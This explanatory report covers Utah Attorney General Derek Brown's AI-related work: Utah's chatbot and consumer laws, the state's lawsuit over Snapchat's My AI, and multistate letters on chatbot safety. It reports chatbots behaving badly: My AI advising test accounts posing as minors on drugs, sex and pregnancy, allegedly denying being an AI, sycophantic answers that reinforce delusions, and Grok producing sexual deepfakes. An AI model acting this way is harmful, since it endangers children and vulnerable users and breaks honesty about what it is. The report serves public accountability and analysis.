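# Utah Attorney General Derek Brown on chatbot safety and state AI regulation

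## Who is Derek Brown, and what can he do about AI?

Derek Brown is an American lawyer and Republican politician who has been attorney general of Utah since January 2025. A state attorney general is a state's chief legal officer, who represents its agencies in court and enforces many of its consumer laws. Brown has sued Snap over My AI, the chatbot inside Snapchat, and with North Carolina's Jeff Jackson he chairs an AI Task Force of state attorneys general. He has also signed letters opposing a federal ban on state AI laws. (Nick Brown, who speaks on AI too, is the attorney general of Washington State.)

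Derek Brown's powers over AI companies come from Utah's consumer laws, and no statute makes him the state's AI regulator. Under most of these laws, he acts as lawyer for another agency, the Division of Consumer Protection, whose director can fine a company without going to court.

### Career and office

Brown studied at Brigham Young University and Pepperdine's law school, then clerked at the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit. The National Association of Attorneys General gives dates for his later career. In 2002 Mike Lee, later a US senator, recruited him to the law firm Sidley Austin, where he practiced constitutional and appellate law until 2004. He was counsel to Senator Bob Bennett until 2006 and to Senator Orrin Hatch until 2007, then taught communications law at Brigham Young. He was elected to the Utah House of Representatives in 2010, and in January 2014 Lee invited him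 to join his staff. *Derek Brown*, the official biography from the Utah Attorney General's Office, also lists his chairmanship of the Utah Republican Party from 2019 to 2021.

Brown began his run for attorney general in the winter of 2023, planning to challenge the incumbent, Sean Reyes, in the Republican primary. Reyes then dropped out (Deseret News, 2024), and Brown won the open seat in November 2024. The post does not depend on the governor. Voters have elected the attorney general separately, to four-year terms, since statehood in 1896, according to the Utah Attorney General's Office.

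Brown's stated plans for the office were mostly about how to run it. In a profile by Brigham Tomco for Deseret News (2025), published days before the inauguration, he said he wanted a set of "best practices" that would become the "gold standard" for the office in the years ahead. He said his family had put its assets in a blind trust, and he promised to leave his nonprofit boards and find a way to refuse donations from people with business before the office. He also hoped to bring in AI and other technology for the office's own use, according to KSL's *Attorney General-elect Derek Brown plans to modernize the office using AI*.

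At his first press conference, Brown said he would continue all of Reyes's lawsuits, including the state's cases against social media companies, though he did not rule out changing his mind (Deseret News, 2025). "My role as the attorney general is to defend the law," he told reporters.

### How a Utah consumer case works

The Division of Consumer Protection is the part of Utah's Department of Commerce that investigates unfair business practices. As of 2025, it administered 29 chapters of state law, including those on music licensing, pawnshops and online dating. A single complaint can start a case. For example, a customer can report a company that refuses to honor a promise made by its chatbot, as Gephardt explained in *Utah lawmakers bolster AI consumer protection laws*. After the Division investigates, its director may impose an administrative fine, or the Division may sue. If it sues,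 the attorney general's lawyers represent it, and Brown's name is on the court papers.

Two general statutes matter most for AI, and they work differently.

The Consumer Sales Practices Act is Utah's general law against deceptive and unconscionable conduct toward consumers. It forbids suppliers (roughly, anyone who sells to consumers) from deceiving them in connection with a transaction, whether before, during or after the sale. It also lists many specific deceptions, which count as violations if the supplier commits them "knowingly or intentionally". Most are older sales tactics, such as fake going-out-of-business sales. A few fit chatbots well: claiming that a product has uses or benefits it lacks, or that the supplier holds a license or certification it does not. The Act separately forbids unconscionable conduct, which covers dealings so one-sided or oppressive that a court will not tolerate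 them even if nobody lied.

The Utah Code's *Actions by the division* (2025) lets the Division ask a court to declare a practice unlawful, stop it by injunction, and order disgorgement, making the company give up what it gained from the violation. Courts can also impose fines, and the Utah Legislature's *Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025) clarified which factors they should weigh when setting them.

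The Consumer Privacy Act requires the companies it covers to tell Utah residents what personal data they collect, and to let residents opt out of targeted advertising and the sale of their data. Before processing sensitive data, such as health conditions, religious beliefs or a person's location to within 1,750 feet, a company must give clear notice and a chance to refuse. The Division takes complaints and investigates. If it finds a likely violation, it refers the matter to the attorney general, who brings the action himself rather than only serving as counsel.

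However, he can sue only if the company fails to fix the violation within 30 days. The remedies are then actual damages to consumers plus up to $7,500 for each violation, according to The Art of Service's *Utah Consumer Privacy Act*. The $7,500 maximum is three times the usual limit in Utah's AI statutes.

### The AI statutes

Utah has passed three laws that deal directly with AI systems that talk to consumers. Senator Kirk Cullimore and Representative Jefferson Moss sponsored all three. Brown wrote none of them, and the first law had been in force for eight months when he took office.

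That first law, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (SB 149, 2024), created the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act. Its most important rule is that a company that breaks a consumer law enforced by the Division cannot use as a defense that generative AI made the statement or did the act. Without that rule, a company could try to argue that the model, not the company, had misled the customer. SB 149 also applies this principle to criminal law, so a person who intentionally prompts an AI to commit an offense may be guilty of it.

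The rest of SB 149's consumer provisions concerned disclosure. Anyone using generative AI in an activity that the Division polices had to disclose it if the other person asked. People in licensed occupations, such as therapists, had to disclose it prominently at the start, even if nobody asked.

A year later the legislature narrowed both duties (Gluck, 2025, *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation*). Under SB 226, the *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2025), consumers now have to make a "clear and unambiguous request" to find out whether they are dealing with a human. Licensed professionals have to disclose AI use unprompted only in "high-risk" interactions, which include collecting health, financial or biometric data and giving advice a person might rely on for a significant decision, such as mental health advice. SB 226 also added a safe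 harbor under which the Division cannot bring an enforcement action over disclosure if the AI clearly identifies itself as AI at the outset and throughout the conversation.

SB 226 kept the rule against blaming the AI for a violation. Under the bill, breaching its disclosure duties also violates the Consumer Sales Practices Act, and fines can reach $2,500 per violation. The attorney general advises and represents the Division. The bill also postponed the expiry of the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act from May 2025 to July 1, 2027. That date applies to the chapter covering the state's AI office and its testing program; the disclosure duties are now in a separate chapter.

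HB 452, *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), is the Utah law closest to chatbot safety. It took effect on May 7, 2025, and covers only mental health chatbots. To count as one, a product must use generative AI to hold interactive conversations like the "confidential communications" a person would have with a licensed mental health therapist. It must also be a product that its supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, can provide therapy or help someone manage or treat a mental health condition. The law excludes scripted tools, such as guided meditations, and programs that only match people with a human therapist.

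The second condition is the one I would expect lawyers to fight over.

General-purpose assistants are not presented as providing treatment, but people confide in them, and a court would have to decide what a reasonable person believes about them.

For products inside the definition, HB 452 requires a clear notice that the chatbot is AI and not a human, at three moments:

- before the user can reach the chatbot's features;
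- at the start of any interaction after a gap of more than seven days;
- whenever the user asks whether AI is involved.

The supplier may not sell or share what Utah users type, or health information that identifies them. The exceptions cover only health information. A health care provider may request it with the user's consent, a health plan may receive it at the user's request, and a contractor may receive what it needs to keep the chatbot working, under federal health privacy rules. The chatbot may advertise inside a conversation if it labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship, but the supplier may not use a person's messages to choose which products to advertise or to tailor the advertisement. For example, someone who types that they cannot sleep should not get an advertisement for sleeping pills because of that message.

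HB 452 also gives companies a defense, but only against actions under the state's occupational licensing law, such as a charge of practicing therapy without a license. The defense does not apply to HB 452's own fines for missing notices or misused data. To qualify, a supplier must write a safety policy, file it with the state's Division of Professional Licensing (a separate body from the Division of Consumer Protection), keep records of its models and training data, and have been following the policy at the time of the alleged violation. The policy must describe, among many other things, how licensed therapists take part in development, how the company tests that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a human, and how it responds in real time to an acute risk of physical harm.

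### What a missing disclosure could cost

Suppose the 2025 text of HB 452 applies to a hypothetical therapy app with 1,000 Utah users, each paying $20 a month. For three months, the app shows no notice that it is AI. During that time, 100 users ask directly whether they are talking to a person, and the chatbot avoids answering.

The Division's director can impose an administrative fine of up to $2,500 per violation, or the Division can sue and ask a court for a fine up to the same amount. If each user's missing first notice counts as one violation and each dodged question as another, there are 1,100 violations and the maximum is $2.75 million. But HB 452 has no rule for counting violations, and if the director or a court treated the whole failure as a single violation, the maximum would be $2,500.

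A court could also order the company to give up money it received in violation of the law, and could direct that money to the users. Here, that would be at most $60,000 in subscriptions. If the Division won a judgment, the court would have to award it attorney fees, court costs and the cost of the investigation. If the company violated a resulting order, it would face a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, and the attorney general may sue on the Division's behalf to collect it.

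Dodging the 100 questions probably breached SB 226 too, if the questions were clear enough, and could add as much as $250,000 in fines. It is unclear whether a court would allow two fines for one evasive answer. The company could not defend itself by arguing that the model produced the answers on its own. A filed safety policy would not protect it either, even in a licensing case, because the policy must ensure that users know they are dealing with AI. This company would have broken its own policy and lost the defense.

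### What changed in 2026

Those fines and roles date from 2025. Effective May 6, 2026, the Utah Legislature's *Consumer Protection Modifications* (2026), or SB 38, amended HB 452's sections on definitions and enforcement and the Consumer Sales Practices Act's section on court actions. Its listed changes include adding provisions on when the attorney general advises and represents the Division, and removing references to his enforcement powers in relation to it. A case about more recent conduct would therefore depend on the 2026 wording.

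There are no known fines or lawsuits under HB 452. This is weak evidence that companies comply, because the Division can fine them without going to court.

Utah also grants AI companies supervised exemptions from its rules, and one trial made it the first state to let AI renew patients' prescriptions, according to KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which is part of the Department of Commerce and not under Brown, negotiates each exemption with the company and the relevant agency. Under the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), an exemption lasts up to 12 months and can be extended at most twice, for a year each time, and the office must audit the company regularly during the exemption.

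In 2026 the legislature nearly passed a broader chatbot law, HB 438, the Companion Chatbot Safety Act, which covered apps that simulate an ongoing emotional or social relationship. According to the Better Utah Institute's summary, operators would have had to stop their chatbots from encouraging suicide or self-harm and direct users who expressed such thoughts to crisis resources. Minors would have received a reminder every three hours that they were talking to an AI. The bill passed the House 68 to 1 but fell three votes short in the Senate, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*. HB 286, a bill on the most powerful AI models, stalled in the same session after the White House opposed it. Without HB 438, a companion chatbot that does not count as a mental health chatbot remains subject mainly to SB 226's disclosure duty and the two general consumer acts.

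## What does Utah accuse Snapchat's chatbot of, and how has the case gone?

Utah accuses Snap of giving My AI to children without proper testing, promising that it was safe, and passing on users' conversations and locations without telling them. The state sued in Utah's Third District Court on June 30, 2025. In March 2026, a federal judge dismissed Snap's attempt to block that suit without deciding whether the accusations are true.

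The chatbot takes up about 15 of the roughly 90 pages in the Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *Complaint and Jury Demand*. Most of the rest concerns older features such as disappearing messages, beauty filters and a map of friends' locations. The Division and the State of Utah, acting through Brown, are suing Snap under Utah's two general consumer acts, not its AI statutes. They want a jury trial, an injunction, the money Snap gained from the alleged violations, and both damages and fines "well in excess of $300,000".

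The Utah Department of Commerce announced the suit in a news release headlined *Utah Sues Snapchat For Unleashing Experimental AI Technology On Young Users* (2025). Brown said in the release that Snapchat's features help sexual predators and drug dealers target children and that his office "will not be deterred", but he did not mention the chatbot.

### The launch and the promises

Snap first offered My AI to paying subscribers. In March 2023 The Washington Post tested that version with accounts listed as belonging to a 15-year-old and a 13-year-old. My AI advised the first on hiding alcohol and drugs from a parent, and the second on a sexual encounter with an adult. Utah alleges that Snap played down these findings in public and released the chatbot to all users two months later. (Snap dates the release to April 2023, Utah to May.)

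Utah also alleges that Snap tested My AI for "an unusually short time". The version of the complaint filed in June 2025 does not give the length of the testing, and much of the surrounding text is redacted.

Snap told users that it had built My AI with "safety in mind". In February 2024, it told the Senate Judiciary Committee that it had programmed the chatbot to consider a user's age group and to follow Snapchat's Community Guidelines, which prohibit sexual content and illegal activities. Snap also published warnings that My AI's answers could be biased, misleading or harmful. Utah calls these warnings "fine print".

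Utah's complaint has a redacted passage about what parents could not do during My AI's first eight months. The next sentence refers to Snap finally allowing "this option", so the missing words are probably about turning the chatbot off for a child. Snap's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), filed in federal court 11 days before Utah sued, points out that parents can now block My AI from replying to their child. Utah objects that parents must first create their own account in Snap's Family Center, a set of parental tools that few of them use.

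### What the Division's testers found

Investigators at the Division posed as minors on test accounts and talked to My AI. On one account, the tester asked whether the chatbot remembered their age. It replied that it had no age on file but could remember one. The tester said 12, a year below Snapchat's minimum age, and the chatbot continued the conversation. The tester then claimed to be eight, and My AI asked what they liked to do for fun.

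The tester, using an account with a stated age of 15, asked for help flirting with an adult Spanish teacher. My AI suggested asking him to meet outside school. When the tester asked how to push the boundaries, it proposed a sexually suggestive remark. It also gave a tester who stated their age as 10 and as 12 detailed advice on getting pregnant. New users see a warning, but restarting the app let them use the chatbot without accepting it.

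If Utah reports these conversations accurately, My AI could give such answers at the time. The conversations are also evidence against Snap's promise about age, because a chatbot that keeps chatting with a user who says they are eight is not taking age into account in any useful way.

The screenshots do not show how often My AI gives such replies. Investigators wrote the prompts, and the state chose which screenshots to print and did not say in its account of the tests how many conversations there were. Investigators also had to push the chatbot somewhat in the exchange about the teacher. But even a very low failure rate could matter. The complaint cites a 2023 estimate that 150 million people had sent My AI nearly 10 billion messages. If one message in a million got a reply like these, there would be about 10,000 such replies. Finding the real rate would take a large sample of actual conversations,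 which Snap is better placed to supply than Utah.

The tests have another weakness as evidence for the privacy claim, because no eight-year-old was using the account and the Consumer Privacy Act's parental consent rule covers data about a "known child". Utah alleges that Snap "knows, or has reason to know" that many users are under 13. A court may therefore have to decide whether a company knows a child's age once the child has told its chatbot.

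### Where the locations and conversations go

Snapchat's Ghost Mode hides a user's location from friends. Utah alleges that My AI still collects the location, and that the app does not disclose this when someone turns Ghost Mode on. The app shows only a message that friends can't see the location. Snap explains on a support page that any location a user shares with Snapchat also goes to My AI, "even in Ghost Mode".

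So the two sides may not disagree much about how Ghost Mode works. The message on the screen is literally true, and Utah has to show that it misleads people anyway. Snap and Utah do seem to disagree about the default settings. Snap says it turns location sharing off by default for users aged 13 to 17, while Utah alleges that My AI collects location under the default settings.

My AI runs on OpenAI's technology, and Utah also alleges that OpenAI receives and stores what users type. According to the Utah Division of Consumer Protection, Snap did not mention OpenAI in its privacy policy and claimed there that it does not share private communications with service providers. Users could learn of OpenAI's role only from a support page. Snap responds that it does tell users in the policy that their information may go to service providers and business partners.

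Utah makes a similar charge about Microsoft's advertising arm, which began supplying sponsored links inside My AI in 2023. Snap says it gives advertisers nothing that directly identifies a user, such as a name, phone number or email address. That assurance doesn't rule out sharing the conversations themselves, which can contain sensitive details, such as a user's health, even without a name attached.

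### Which charge supports which count

The complaint has three counts, and My AI appears in all of them. Counts I and II are for unconscionable and deceptive conduct under the Consumer Sales Practices Act, and Count III is for violations of the Consumer Privacy Act.

| Allegation about My AI | Count |
|---|---|
| Snap knew the risks and launched without adequate testing or safeguards | I |
| It is one of several features designed to be addictive | I |
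| It is one of several features that facilitate drug sales and the sexual exploitation of children | I |
| Snap falsely promised that it was safe, followed the guidelines and considered age | II |
| Snap did not properly disclose location collection in Ghost Mode | II and III |
| Snap did not properly disclose sharing data with OpenAI | II and III |
| Snap did not properly disclose sharing data with Microsoft | II |
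| Snap collected data from children under 13 without parental consent | III |

No count mentions the eight months without a parental control. That allegation fits best with the missing safeguards in Count I and may also support the parental consent claim in Count III.

### The "reckless" launch

Count I depends heavily on what Snap knew before it released My AI. In July 2025 the state published a version of the complaint with most redactions removed that included internal messages on this point. Senior engineering managers had called the rollout "reckless" because of insufficient testing, according to Utah Policy's *Majority of Utah's Snapchat lawsuit unredacted, exposing "reckless" AI rollout*, which reproduces the state's announcement. Employees warned that the chatbot "hallucinates answers" and "can be tricked into saying just about anything". The state also said Snap shared My AI conversations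 with OpenAI and Microsoft Advertising.

I think these messages are more damaging than the Division's tests, because they come from Snap's own staff and concern what the company knew. But Utah selected them, and its announcement doesn't include their dates or the rest of the discussions. Later changes may have satisfied the staff who objected.

McKellar reports in *Redacted details in Utah's Snapchat lawsuit are now public* that Snap replied that it had added safety and privacy protections to My AI since the launch and continued to monitor it. Later fixes would not rebut a claim about the launch itself, though they could affect whether a court still needs to order changes.

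Snap also says it has invested hundreds of millions of dollars in moderation, safety and law enforcement teams in the past few years. Since 2020 it has doubled its Trust and Safety team and tripled the team that works with law enforcement. These figures cover the whole app, so they are weak evidence of how carefully Snap tested its chatbot.

### The First Amendment and Section 230

Snap has two main legal defenses, both based on federal law.

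The first is free speech. In 2024 a federal judge blocked Utah's Minor Protection in Social Media Act, which required platforms to check users' ages, because it probably violated the First Amendment. Snap argues that Brown is trying to impose the same age checks through lawsuits. It cites as evidence of his intentions a comment he made before taking office, that he wanted to "ratchet up" the office's work on social media cases.

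This defense is stronger against some of Utah's claims than others. If a court ordered Snap to keep children under 13 off the app, Snap might well need stricter age checks, but it could tell users that OpenAI receives their messages without checking anyone's age.

The second defense is Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for content their users post. Specifically, it says a service may not be treated as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". It defines such a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

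My AI's replies do not fit easily within that protection, because no Snapchat user writes them. Snap could argue that they still come from someone else, since OpenAI's model generates them in response to a user's prompt. But a company that is partly responsible for creating a text counts as one of its providers, and Snap told the Senate committee that it had programmed My AI to follow its guidelines. That statement would make it hard for Snap to deny any part in creating the replies.

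Several of the charges are about Snap's own promises and its handling of data, so they do not depend on the chatbot's replies. Snap argues that Section 230 also stops Utah from recasting claims about content as claims about misrepresentation. That argument seems stronger for users' posts than for Snap's own statements about its chatbot.

Courts in Utah have already limited the Section 230 defense in other social media cases. Federal judge Robert Shelby held that Section 230 did not bar the state from restricting autoplay, endless scrolling and notifications on minors' accounts, because these are the platforms' own conduct, according to KSL's *Federal judge dismisses claim in lawsuit against Utah's social media laws*. A state judge also let Utah's consumer case against TikTok proceed despite the same defense, according to KSL's *Judge rejects TikTok's request to dismiss Utah lawsuit*. Those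 rulings help Utah with Snapchat's design features, but neither was about text written by a chatbot.

### Snap's federal case against Brown

The Division had been investigating Snap since 2023. On May 22, 2025, Brown's office formally notified the company of violations of the Consumer Privacy Act, starting the 30-day period for fixing them. The notice covered sharing data with a third party, collecting sensitive data through My AI, and collecting data from children under 13.

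Snap sued Brown and Katherine Hass, the Division's director, on June 19, two days before the period ended. It asked the federal court in Utah to bar them from suing Snap or opening new investigations over nine topics, including the information generated when users talk to My AI.

Snap then asked for a temporary restraining order without notifying the state. Judge Jill Parrish of the US District Court for the District of Utah refused on June 23. In her *Memorandum Decision and Order Denying Ex Parte Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*, she called the emergency "entirely self-created" because Snap had waited almost the whole month to ask for help. She found it hard to see how merely being sued could cause irreparable harm when Snap could defend itself in court. She also noted that the blocked social media law was a different statute, so the ruling against it did little to help Snap.

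Utah filed its state case a week later. In August, Brown's office asked Parrish to dismiss Snap's suit under a doctrine called *Younger* abstention, after the 1971 Supreme Court case *Younger v. Harris*. A federal court normally has to hear a case within its jurisdiction. Under *Younger*, it must stay out if hearing the case would interfere with certain state proceedings, including many civil enforcement cases. The Utah Attorney General's *Motion to Dismiss Under Rule 12(b)(1) and 12(b)(6)* (2025) sets out three conditions:

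- A state case is under way. It can have started after the federal one, as long as the federal court had not yet done anything substantial on the merits. Utah argued that refusing the restraining order did not count.
- The state case involves an important state interest, here consumer protection.
- The company can raise its federal defenses in the state court.

The doctrine exists out of respect for state courts, which also have to apply the US Constitution. Without it, a company facing a state enforcement action could often go to federal court and have two judges working on the same dispute. It has exceptions, such as when the state sues in bad faith.

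Snap's lawyer argued that the company had already won on the First Amendment in federal court and should not have to argue the issue again in state court. Parrish was not persuaded and told him at a hearing that Snap's approach "borders on blatant forum shopping", meaning looking for a friendlier court, according to Courthouse News' *Utah defends social media child protection laws against Snapchat suit*.

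She dismissed the suit on March 24, 2026. According to MLex's *US judge dismisses Snap lawsuit against Utah over child safety enforcement* (2026), she found that Utah had not sued in bad faith and that no extraordinary circumstances justified federal intervention. Brown won on where the case should be heard, but the ruling did not address My AI's safety, and Snap can still raise the First Amendment and Section 230 in state court.

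### The state case and its neighbors

Utah's own case has no publicly reported trial date, settlement or ruling on the My AI claims. In August 2026, the timeline on the Utah Attorney General's *Social media litigation* page still ended with the filing against Snap. This is weak evidence that nothing has happened since, because the timeline mostly lists new lawsuits and omits even the state's win against TikTok's motion to dismiss.

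Utah's settlement with Meta is the best guide to what the state might accept from Snap. On August 26, 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to end a case brought by 47 states, with at least $212 million expected to go to Utah over ten years. Meta also agreed to limit young users to two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook and to block their access from midnight to 6 a.m. "This was always about forcing the industry to make changes," Brown said in KSL's *The next Big Tobacco?*. A similar deal with Snap would address compulsive use, but a time limit would not change what My AI says or where its data goes.

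In early November 2026, Snap settled a separate social media addiction suit before a trial at which its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, was due to testify (Bell, 2026, *Snap settles social media addiction lawsuit to avoid trial*).

Days later, on November 5, West Virginia's attorney general, JB McCuskey, filed a consumer protection suit with many of the same charges about My AI, including the rushed launch and location collection in Ghost Mode. Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat and Its My AI Chatbot* (2026) also lists an allegation that My AI denied being an AI, claimed to be a 25-year-old man and proposed meeting a supposed 13-year-old, which goes beyond what Utah's tests found. West Virginia also relies on the Washington Post's 2023 tests, so the two states' evidence partly overlaps.

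## What have Brown and other attorneys general asked of AI companies?

Brown and his colleagues have asked AI companies to keep chatbots from sexualizing children, to test them for flattering and delusional answers, and to stop people from using them to make sexual deepfakes. They made these requests in sign-on letters, which state a shared position but have no legal force. The AI Task Force that Brown chairs with Jackson aims to develop safeguards with the companies' help, but none are public so far. In October 2026 eight states, not including Utah, sued OpenAI, one of the task force's partners, over ChatGPT.

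Utah signed all of these letters:

| Date | Subject | Recipients | Signers | Utah's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 22, 2025 | Sexual deepfakes (two letters) | Search engines and payment platforms | 47 | Co-sponsor |
| August 25, 2025 | Chatbots and children | 13 AI companies | 44 | Signer |
| December 9, 2025 | Flattering and delusional output | The same 13 companies | 42 | Signer |
| January 23, 2026 | Sexual images made by Grok | xAI | 35 | Co-leader |

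### Chatbots and children

In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Later that month 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and 12 other companies. The Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025) lists the others as Anthropic, Apple, Chai AI, Character Technologies, Google, Luka, Microsoft, Nomi AI, OpenAI, Perplexity, Replika and xAI. Snap was not on the list, although Utah had sued it over My AI eight weeks earlier.

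Tennessee, Illinois, North Carolina and South Carolina led the effort, and the National Association of Attorneys General names Utah among the states that joined them. The attorneys general wanted every company to adopt policies with guardrails against sexualizing children. They ended with the warning "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it," but they didn't say what the guardrails should be or propose any specific enforcement action.

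The attorneys general also wrote that conduct illegal for a human "is not excusable simply because it is done by a machine", as quoted in 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*. Utah had already put a version of this principle into law in 2024, barring companies from blaming generative AI for violations of consumer protection law.

Replika told 404 Media that it shared the attorneys general's commitment to protecting children. It said it had designed its chatbot only for adults and enforced age limits at sign-up. Meta did not immediately respond to the outlet.

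### Flattery and delusion

The December letter is much more specific. Pennsylvania, New Jersey, West Virginia and Massachusetts led it. In the copy published by the Iowa Attorney General (2025), the signature page lists Derek Brown for Utah and Nick Brown for Washington.

It first addresses sycophancy, which the attorneys general define as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. They partly blame a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training then makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rated highly. Since people often like to hear that they are right, a model can learn to agree with them even when they are wrong. That agreement can be dangerous for someone who is starting to lose touch with reality. One chatbot reassured its user that "Crazy people don't ask 'Am I crazy'".

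The attorneys general linked such answers to several deaths, including the suicides of a 14-year-old in Florida and a 16-year-old in California, and to poisonings and hospitalizations for psychosis. They relied mostly on press reports and court papers for these cases, but said many of their offices had received similar complaints about chatbots and children.

They made 16 demands. The main ones were:

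- **Before release:** test models for harmful sycophantic and delusional output, publish the results, and let outside researchers evaluate the models and publish their findings without the company's approval.
- **After release:** keep a public log of incidents, tell users who may have seen harmful output, and recall a product if the company cannot fix it.
- **Inside the company:** keep decisions about safety separate from decisions about revenue, make named executives responsible, and protect employees who raise concerns.
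- **For children:** block output that encourages grooming, drug use, violence, self-harm or secrecy from parents, and adapt conversations to the user's age.

The attorneys general also asked companies to display a permanent warning on the screen where people type and to submit to independent audits that state and federal regulators can review.

Some of this would be hard to apply as written. The attorneys general define a "delusional output" as one that is false or likely to mislead the user, so a wrong train time would count. A company would have to decide which of its chatbot's many errors are "potentially harmful" enough to report to users. A company could recall a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it could not take back a model that people have already downloaded.

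The attorneys general warned that companies without adequate safeguards "may" be breaking state law. They cited statutes from states such as Maryland, New Jersey and Vermont, but none from Utah. Utah's AI statutes do not generally require companies to hire outside auditors or recall chatbots. To enforce those demands, Brown would probably have to argue that selling a chatbot without such precautions is deceptive or unconscionable under the Consumer Sales Practices Act.

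The attorneys general gave the companies until January 16, 2026, to commit to the changes. They also asked the companies to schedule meetings with Pennsylvania and New Jersey, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). Friedman (2025) reports in *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say* that OpenAI issued a statement and Microsoft declined to comment. There is no public sign that any of the 13 companies accepted the whole list by the deadline.

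The letter could still matter in court, because a company that has received a detailed warning will find it harder to deny that it acted knowingly. Utah must show this for many of the deceptions listed in the Act.

### Sexual deepfakes

Brown played a larger part in two August 2025 letters on deepfakes, here meaning computer-generated sexual images of real people made without their consent. Vermont's attorney general, Charity Clark, wrote the letters, and Brown co-sponsored them with the attorneys general of Kentucky, Massachusetts, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. The National Association of Attorneys General (2025) lists Utah among the six lead states.

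In one letter, the attorneys general asked the companies behind three search engines (Google, Bing and Yahoo) to treat queries such as "undress apps" and "deepfake porn" much like "how to build a bomb", for which search engines already limit results, and to add warnings and links that lead users elsewhere, according to the Utah Attorney General. The other letter asked payment platforms to cut off sellers they learn are connected to deepfake tools or content. The National Association of Attorneys General's *State and Territory Attorneys General Urge Tech and Payment Platforms* (2025) lists Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Apple Pay and Google Pay among the recipients. None of the companies is known to have replied publicly.

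Going after these intermediaries makes sense. An app that "undresses" people in photos may have an anonymous developer in another country, but it still needs customers to find it and a way to take their money.

Brown wrote on X that it was "alarming" how many high school students had become victims of deepfake pornography and that "we must stay ahead of the curve", according to KSL's *Utah attorney general joins national push to curb deepfake pornography*. The article cites a 2023 report by Home Security Heroes that counted 21,019 pornographic deepfakes online, up from 3,725 a year earlier.

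xAI's chatbot Grok generated and posted 4.4 million images in nine days around the start of 2026, and at least 41% of them were sexualized images of women, according to a New York Times report quoted in the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Demanding xAI Stop Creating* (2026). That is at least 1.8 million sexualized images, though not every one shows a real person who objected to it.

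Brown led the response with Jackson and the attorneys general of Connecticut and Pennsylvania, according to State AG Report's *AGs Demand xAI Do More to Stop Grok Deepfakes*. On January 23 they and 31 colleagues asked xAI to explain how it would:

- make Grok unable to produce nonconsensual sexual images;
- remove the existing ones;
- act against the users who made them;
- let people on X, the social network xAI owned, control whether Grok can edit their content.

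By then xAI had taken some measures, which the attorneys general acknowledged seemed to have reduced the number of sexualized images, but they wanted assurance that the measures worked. Federal law also supported their second demand, because the Take It Down Act would require platforms to remove such images on request starting in May 2026. xAI is not known to have replied publicly to the letter.

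Attorneys general took at least two more joint actions in 2026, but Utah's participation in them is unconfirmed. In August, Iowa led 15 states in an inquiry into a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In October, 40 attorneys general intervened in the bankruptcy of Character Technologies, which had received both chatbot letters. They asked the court to protect children and consumers in any sale of the business or its assets, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026). Through its chats, the company had collected sensitive data that a buyer might want.

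### The AI Task Force

Brown and Jackson announced the AI Task Force on November 13, 2025, in a joint release with OpenAI and Microsoft as named partners. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorneys General Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown Launch Nationwide Bipartisan AI Task* (2025) gives it three jobs:

1. Identify emerging AI issues with the help of law enforcement, experts and other interested parties.
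2. Develop basic safeguards that AI developers should follow, especially to protect children.
3. Run a standing forum where attorneys general can follow developments in AI and coordinate their responses.

"Freedom means being free from manipulation or exploitation by powerful technologies," Brown said in the Utah Attorney General's announcement. He also promised that the attorneys general would protect society from abuses of AI "before they ever happen". Jackson focused more on Congress, which he said had not passed basic protections. In a joint video, he cited deepfakes and cloned voices used in scams as examples of threats, according to Deseret News.

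The Attorney General Alliance, a nonprofit forum for state attorneys general, facilitates the task force. Brown and Jackson did not explain in their announcement what the companies would do as partners. The companies' role could range from supplying information or commenting on drafts to helping decide on the safeguards.

The task force first met in mid-January 2026, two months after the announcement. The Attorney General Alliance's web page *AI Task Force* describes the three jobs and names the two co-chairs, but lists no other members, no meetings and no safeguards. The task force may have done useful work in private, but without a published standard, parents and other outsiders can't tell what OpenAI or Microsoft has agreed to, if anything, or check whether they are following it.

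Both co-chairs helped lead the letter to xAI, which went out a week after the first meeting. Jackson's office mentioned the task force when it announced the letter but did not say the task force had produced it.

The closest thing to a list of safeguards is still the December letter, which four other states led. Brown signed it less than a month after launching the task force, but his co-chair, Jackson, did not sign, and his reasons are not public.

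### Should attorneys general work with the companies?

The best argument for the partnership is that companies learn about problems first. They can see how people use their chatbots and which safety tests the chatbots fail. An attorney general usually has to investigate to get that information, and investigations are slow. Utah investigated Snap for about two years before suing. A company that agrees to a safeguard can also introduce it in every state at once.

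In their August 2025 letter, the attorneys general admitted that government watchdogs had acted too slowly on social media, and added, "Lesson learned." OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said when the task force launched that state attorneys general have "a key role" in making sure AI earns people's trust. Microsoft's Kia Floyd said working together could promote both innovation and consumer protection.

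One argument against the partnership is that a voluntary safeguard carries no penalty of its own, so a company can agree to it while the public is paying attention and drop it when it becomes expensive. Brown and his co-signers showed similar doubts about companies' promises in the December letter, where they asked for outside audits and for researchers who could publish without permission.

Publishing the safeguards would make them easier to enforce. If a company tells Utah consumers that it follows a safeguard and then doesn't, the state can accuse it of deception, as Utah is already doing with Snap over its promises about My AI. A private understanding between a company and a task force would be much harder to enforce this way, because consumers would not have heard the promise.

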